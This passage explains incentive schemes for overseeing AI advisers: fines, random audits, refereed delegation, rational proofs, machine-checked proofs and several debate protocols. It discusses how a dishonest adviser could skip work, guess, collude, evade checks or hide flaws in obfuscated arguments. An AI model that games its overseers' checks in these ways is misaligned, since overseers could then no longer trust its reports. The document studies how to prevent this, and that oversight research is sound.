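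A developer could speed up the learning by adding known examples of plagiarism and always penalizing them, but the model might then learn to avoid only the methods in those examples. Searching the adviser's memory or its record of library use would raise the chance of detection, but the overseer would have to understand what it found, which is the original problem. Still, a detection method that works once in a thousand times is easier to find than one that works nine times out of ten. AISI notes that training may change an AI system's aims, whereas the senders in most economic models have fixed aims. A penalty could therefore make the adviser honest, or it could teach the adviser to avoid whatever the checks detect.

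Saunders points out that large penalties can also distort honest work. An adviser that hasn't read the whole library may write something that resembles an existing book by accident, and the risk is greater with a popular subject. Suppose an essay on Shakespeare has a 1% chance of resembling 300 existing books. If it does, a check of 1,000 random books would find at least one of them 26% of the time. With a penalty of 9,990 points, the expected loss is about 26 points, more than the essay is worth. An essay on an obscure blog post with a 1% chance of resembling one book has an expected loss of 0.1 points. The adviser will therefore write about the blog post even if the overseer would much rather read about Shakespeare.

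The penalty is too high for the Shakespeare essay because the overseer set it for copying that is hard to detect. A fixed penalty also leads an adviser that is unsure whether its work breaks the rule to prefer the version in which a violation would be hardest to find. Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty to the chance of detecting each violation, so that the expected loss depends on how likely the essay is to break the rule and not on how many books could expose it. The overseer will rarely know the chance of detection exactly, so Saunders proposes using a lower bound. This still deters deliberate copying, but if the bound is too low, the adviser will be more cautious than the overseer would like.

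## Paying for computation that is worth buying

Fines and random checks can also stop an adviser from skipping work that the overseer buys to save its own labour. The overseer should never pay more for such work than it would spend redoing it. If the overseer in the software example could work through its own files for $40, it should pay an adviser at most $40 to do so.

### Auditing work the overseer could redo

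An adviser on a flat fee can pocket the money and guess. To prevent this, the overseer can redo a random share q of the answers itself. When it finds skipped work, it withholds the fee w and charges a fine P. If the work costs the adviser c, doing it earns w − c, while skipping it earns (1 − q)w − qP on average. The adviser does the work when

w − c ≥ (1 − q)w − qP, or q(w + P) ≥ c.

The audit rate times the sum of fee and fine must be at least the effort the adviser would save.

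Suppose the derivation costs the overseer $40 and the adviser $4, the fee is $10, and the overseer redoes 5% of answers. Then 0.05 × (10 + P) must be at least 4, so the fine P must be at least $70. The overseer spends an average of $10 + 0.05 × $40 = $12 per answer, less than a third of what it would spend doing everything itself. Audits at this rate cost an average of $2 per answer, so the fee could rise to $38 before delegation stopped saving money.

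| Share of answers redone | Smallest fine | Overseer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70 | $12 |
| 10% | $30 | $14 |
| 20% | $10 | $18 |
| 40% | $0 | $26 |

The formula assumes that an audit always exposes skipped work. A guess at a yes-or-no answer is right half the time, so an audit that checks only the answer misses half the guesses, and the fine needed at a 5% audit rate rises to $150. The overseer can lower the fine by asking for intermediate results. An adviser that has to guess five independent yes-or-no steps gets them all right only one time in 32, so a fine of $73 is enough.

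The overseer also has to keep auditing even when it finds nothing wrong. Catching a guessed answer recovers $80 in fee and fine, so an audit costing $40 pays for itself only if at least half the answers are guesses. An overseer that audits only when it expects to profit will tolerate a lot of guessing. It does better to commit to audits in advance, for example by using a public lottery draw, held after the adviser submits its answers, to choose which ones to redo.

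### Two advisers and a referee

A second adviser can do the redoing more cheaply than the overseer. Computer scientists call this *refereed delegation*, and *Verde* (2025) applies it to machine-learning programs such as training runs. A client with a trusted referee able to rerun the whole program could simply have asked the referee to run it in the first place. The method therefore asks much less of the referee:

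1. Two advisers run the same program on the same input, and each commits to a record of every intermediate state.
2. If their final answers agree, the referee accepts the answer.
3. If they disagree, the referee compares their states at the halfway point. A match there means that the first disagreement comes later, and a mismatch means that it came earlier. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch.
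4. The referee reruns the single step where the two records first part, and so learns which adviser made a mistake there.

A program with a million steps needs about 20 halvings. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one such protocol is already used commercially to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

The overseer doesn't have to buy every answer twice. Suppose it sends one job in four to both advisers, and neither can tell which jobs the other has. Every four jobs then produce five answers, and the overseer compares two of them. An adviser that skips its work has a 40% chance of losing its $10 fee, an expected loss of $4, which equals what it saves by skipping. The overseer pays $12.50 a job on average, almost the same as with 5% audits, but without any fine.

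This works only if the other adviser did the work. Two advisers that both send a stock answer will agree and get paid, and so will two copies of a model that make the same mistake. The overseer therefore still needs to do an occasional audit of its own. The program must also give identical results on different machines, which ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee. And writing an essay or searching for a new idea involves no fixed sequence of steps to compare.

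### Paying for a count without checking it

An overseer can use a scoring rule to pay for a computation, much as it would for a forecast. Azar and Micali (2012) use this in *Rational Proofs* to buy answers that the overseer could neither find nor check. Their main example is counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. A formula with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ combinations, too many to go through when n is large, but any single combination is easy to test.

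The adviser reports a count y. The overseer picks one combination at random and tests it. It then treats p = y/2ⁿ as a forecast that this combination would satisfy the formula, and pays a version of the Brier score. If b is 1 when the combination satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, the payment simplifies to

2 − 2(b − p)².

If the true share of satisfying combinations is t, the average payment is 2 − 2t(1 − t) − 2(p − t)², which is highest when p = t.

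Suppose an update has three on/off settings, A, B and C, and crashes when C is on and at least one of A and B is on, which is 3 of the 8 combinations. An adviser that reports 3 receives 1.219 if the tested combination crashes and 1.719 if it doesn't, so its expected payment is 3/8 × 1.219 + 5/8 × 1.719 = 1.531. Reporting 2 or 4 earns 1.5 on average. The overseer gets the full count after testing one combination, but it relies entirely on the adviser's self-interest for assurance that the count is right.

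Azar and Micali prove that one message is enough for every problem that, like this one, involves counting easily checked solutions. They assume the adviser has unlimited computing power. For a real adviser, counting takes work, and the reward for precision soon becomes negligible as the number of settings grows. A count that is off by one lowers the reward by 0.031 with three settings but only by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with thirty. An adviser could instead test 1,000 random combinations and report the share that crashed, losing at most 0.0005 on average. That estimate is good enough for an overseer who wants to know how often the update crashes, but not for one who must know whether any combination crashes.

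Covering the adviser's effort raises the price further. Suppose counting costs $4 and an adviser that didn't count would report 4 out of 8. The overseer has to multiply the payments by 128 so that the extra 0.031 earned on average by counting covers the $4. It then pays $196 on average. It can subtract the $192 that a report of 4 always earns, which lowers the average to $4, but the adviser then owes $36 whenever the tested combination crashes. As with forecasts, an overseer that wants to pay nothing for a guess needs an adviser that can lose money.

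### Proofs that a machine can check

An overseer can check every step of a formal proof. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

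The proof is checkable computation, like the factors of RSA-896. An overseer could not have found it on any realistic budget, but could confirm it in minutes on a large server.

People still had to check that the proof established the right statement. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their first criterion was that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement. That statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They also copied it into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The final checks used an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source could not interfere. An overseer offering a reward for a proof should take similar care and settle the formal statement before the offer opens. Otherwise an adviser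 can collect the reward by proving an easier statement under the same name.

A checker can stop early without finding a mistake. In Sutherland's tests, five of the proof's 175,187 modules hit one checker's default step limit and passed with a higher limit. Older versions of two other checkers couldn't process the proof at all. An overseer that treated these results as evidence of mistakes in the proof would have refused to pay for correct work.

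The overseer should pay at most what the result is worth to it, minus the cost of checking it. The cost of redoing the work isn't a useful limit here because the overseer can't redo it. An adviser's minimum price depends on the chance of failure. If each attempt costs $200 and succeeds one time in ten, a reward paid only for success must be at least $2,000. The overseer can cover the cost of checking bad submissions by requiring a small deposit that the adviser loses if a submission fails.

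### Debate as a way to check long calculations

Few questions come with a formal proof, and debate is one way to get long chains of reasoning from AI systems without one. The experiments described earlier measured how judges perform. Researchers use complexity theory to study how much computation a judge could safely get from the debaters if the honest one played as well as possible.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave the original answer in 2018. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates it as the result that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes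 working out who wins many board games under perfect play. A player in these games needs a good reply to every move, just as an honest debater needs a good reply to every argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how much the judge has to read. In *cross-examination*, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts them all or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks Alice's result there against its two inputs. For a calculation built from m simple logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits. For about a million operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits and checks at most one operation.

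### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob can point to the wrong step only if he can find it. Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows at least one assertion is false, but he can't tell which without factoring x. If he challenges a range that has no factor, Alice wins.

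When one of q subclaims is false at each level and Bob has to guess which, he reaches the flaw after d levels with probability 1/q^d. With ten subclaims and six levels, that is one debate in a million, so training would almost never reward Bob for being right. The problem also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments with debate, so it isn't confined to number theory.

An overseer could require Alice to write out her whole argument in a form people can judge, but this would give up the saving that made debate attractive.

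### Letting the opponent give probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* does not require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates their probabilities and how they are correlated. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns money only if she is right, in proportion to the size of his error. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a human judge can answer.

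In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one assertion is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He gives each assertion a 90% chance of being true and Alice's overall claim no chance. Alice can't find the false assertion either, so whichever one she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. This means Bob wins when neither debater can find the flaw.

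The main theorem has two halves. In the first, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An honest Alice then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. The second half covers a dishonest Alice and requires no stability. For each strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payment to at most

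(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. For example, with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, and one who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/256 plus η. Three of the researchers found an error in the original theorem, and the version of July 2026 corrects it with a new definition of stability.

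Bob may need a lot of extra computation. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, and grows with 1/η². The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that consults the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it in practice. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not whether training would find one. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes an exponential-time construction as probably unavoidable and lists the question as an open problem.

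### Challenging a subclaim at random

A newer protocol, from Li, Xun and colleagues' *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), handles the same stable arguments more simply. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or challenges one of her subclaims at random.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a method, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding an error. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single wrong listing could make her claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

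The table shows Bob's chance of catching a false conclusion, 1/ρ³, if the argument has the same form at each of three levels.

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | ρ | Chance of catching a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| All ten steps must be right | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

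In the 66-paper case, 300 debates would catch a false conclusion 99% of the time, although the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final questions. When all ten steps must be right, Bob can do no better than pick one of the 1,000 final questions blindly. Long deductions are therefore a poor fit for both protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Real arguments often mix the two, and according to UK AISI, most practical computations contain at least one unstable step, such as interpreting the question correctly before collecting evidence.

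Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not only on average, and because each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. They also prove that any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers needs at least about ρ^d queries.

An overseer can treat one such debate as an audit that catches a false conclusion 1 time in 64. With the earlier fee of $10 and saved effort of $4, the audit formula gives a fine of 4 × 64 − 10 = $246. The overseer could charge this fine after a single debate instead of running 300. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest adviser would lose about $2.56 a job on average and could still afford the work. Predictable mistakes would do more harm, because Alice could build arguments that lead to questions the judge gets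 wrong. UK AISI lists this as another unsolved problem.

### Whether the hard problems are still hard

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a formula made of three-variable conditions. Many results about hard problems relied on the hypothesis. Theorist Lance Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that OpenAI's algorithm is faster than exponential and also counts the solutions. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts them.

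The adviser in a rational proof counts solutions, so in principle the refutation brings some of this work closer to what an overseer could redo, but it makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers already in use.

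None of the theorems about payment and debate assumes the hypothesis, so they hold even if it is false. Rational proofs work whether or not counting is hard, though an overseer has less reason to pay for a count that is easy to compute. The PSPACE result needs no hardness assumption. Prover-estimator debate measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's, and Li and colleagues' lower bound counts questions to the judge, not computing time.

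The prime-number example works only if factoring is hard. The refutation doesn't make factoring easier, because the best factoring methods were already faster than any the new algorithm offers. But the example now needs a larger number, because AI has helped to factor RSA-896.

A broader assumption is that some answers are easy to check and hard to find. Whether this is true of any problem in the strict, worst-case sense is the P versus NP question, which remains open. An overseer can pay for checkable work before that question is settled, because the work only has to be beyond the overseer's own budget today.

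### Facts that neither side can prove

All the debate theorems start from a problem that both debaters can read and end with small questions that the judge answers correctly. They differ in how they treat claims that neither debater can prove. The PSPACE result rules out such claims about computation, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can work out everything that follows from the problem. Prover-estimator debate allows such claims but rejects arguments that rely on them, so a true conclusion loses along with the false ones if Alice can't break it into stable subclaims that she can answer.

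Computation can't replace access to a private fact. If the adviser's log is on a machine that the overseer can't access, no chain of subclaims about it ends in a question the judge can answer. Bob can keep his estimate at the 0.7 that the shared files justify, and Alice can't show that it should be 0.9. If the judge can fetch the log, the debate can end in a small question about its contents, and the theory applies again. Otherwise, the overseer should leave the log out of the debate and pay for the adviser's forecast once the outcome is known.
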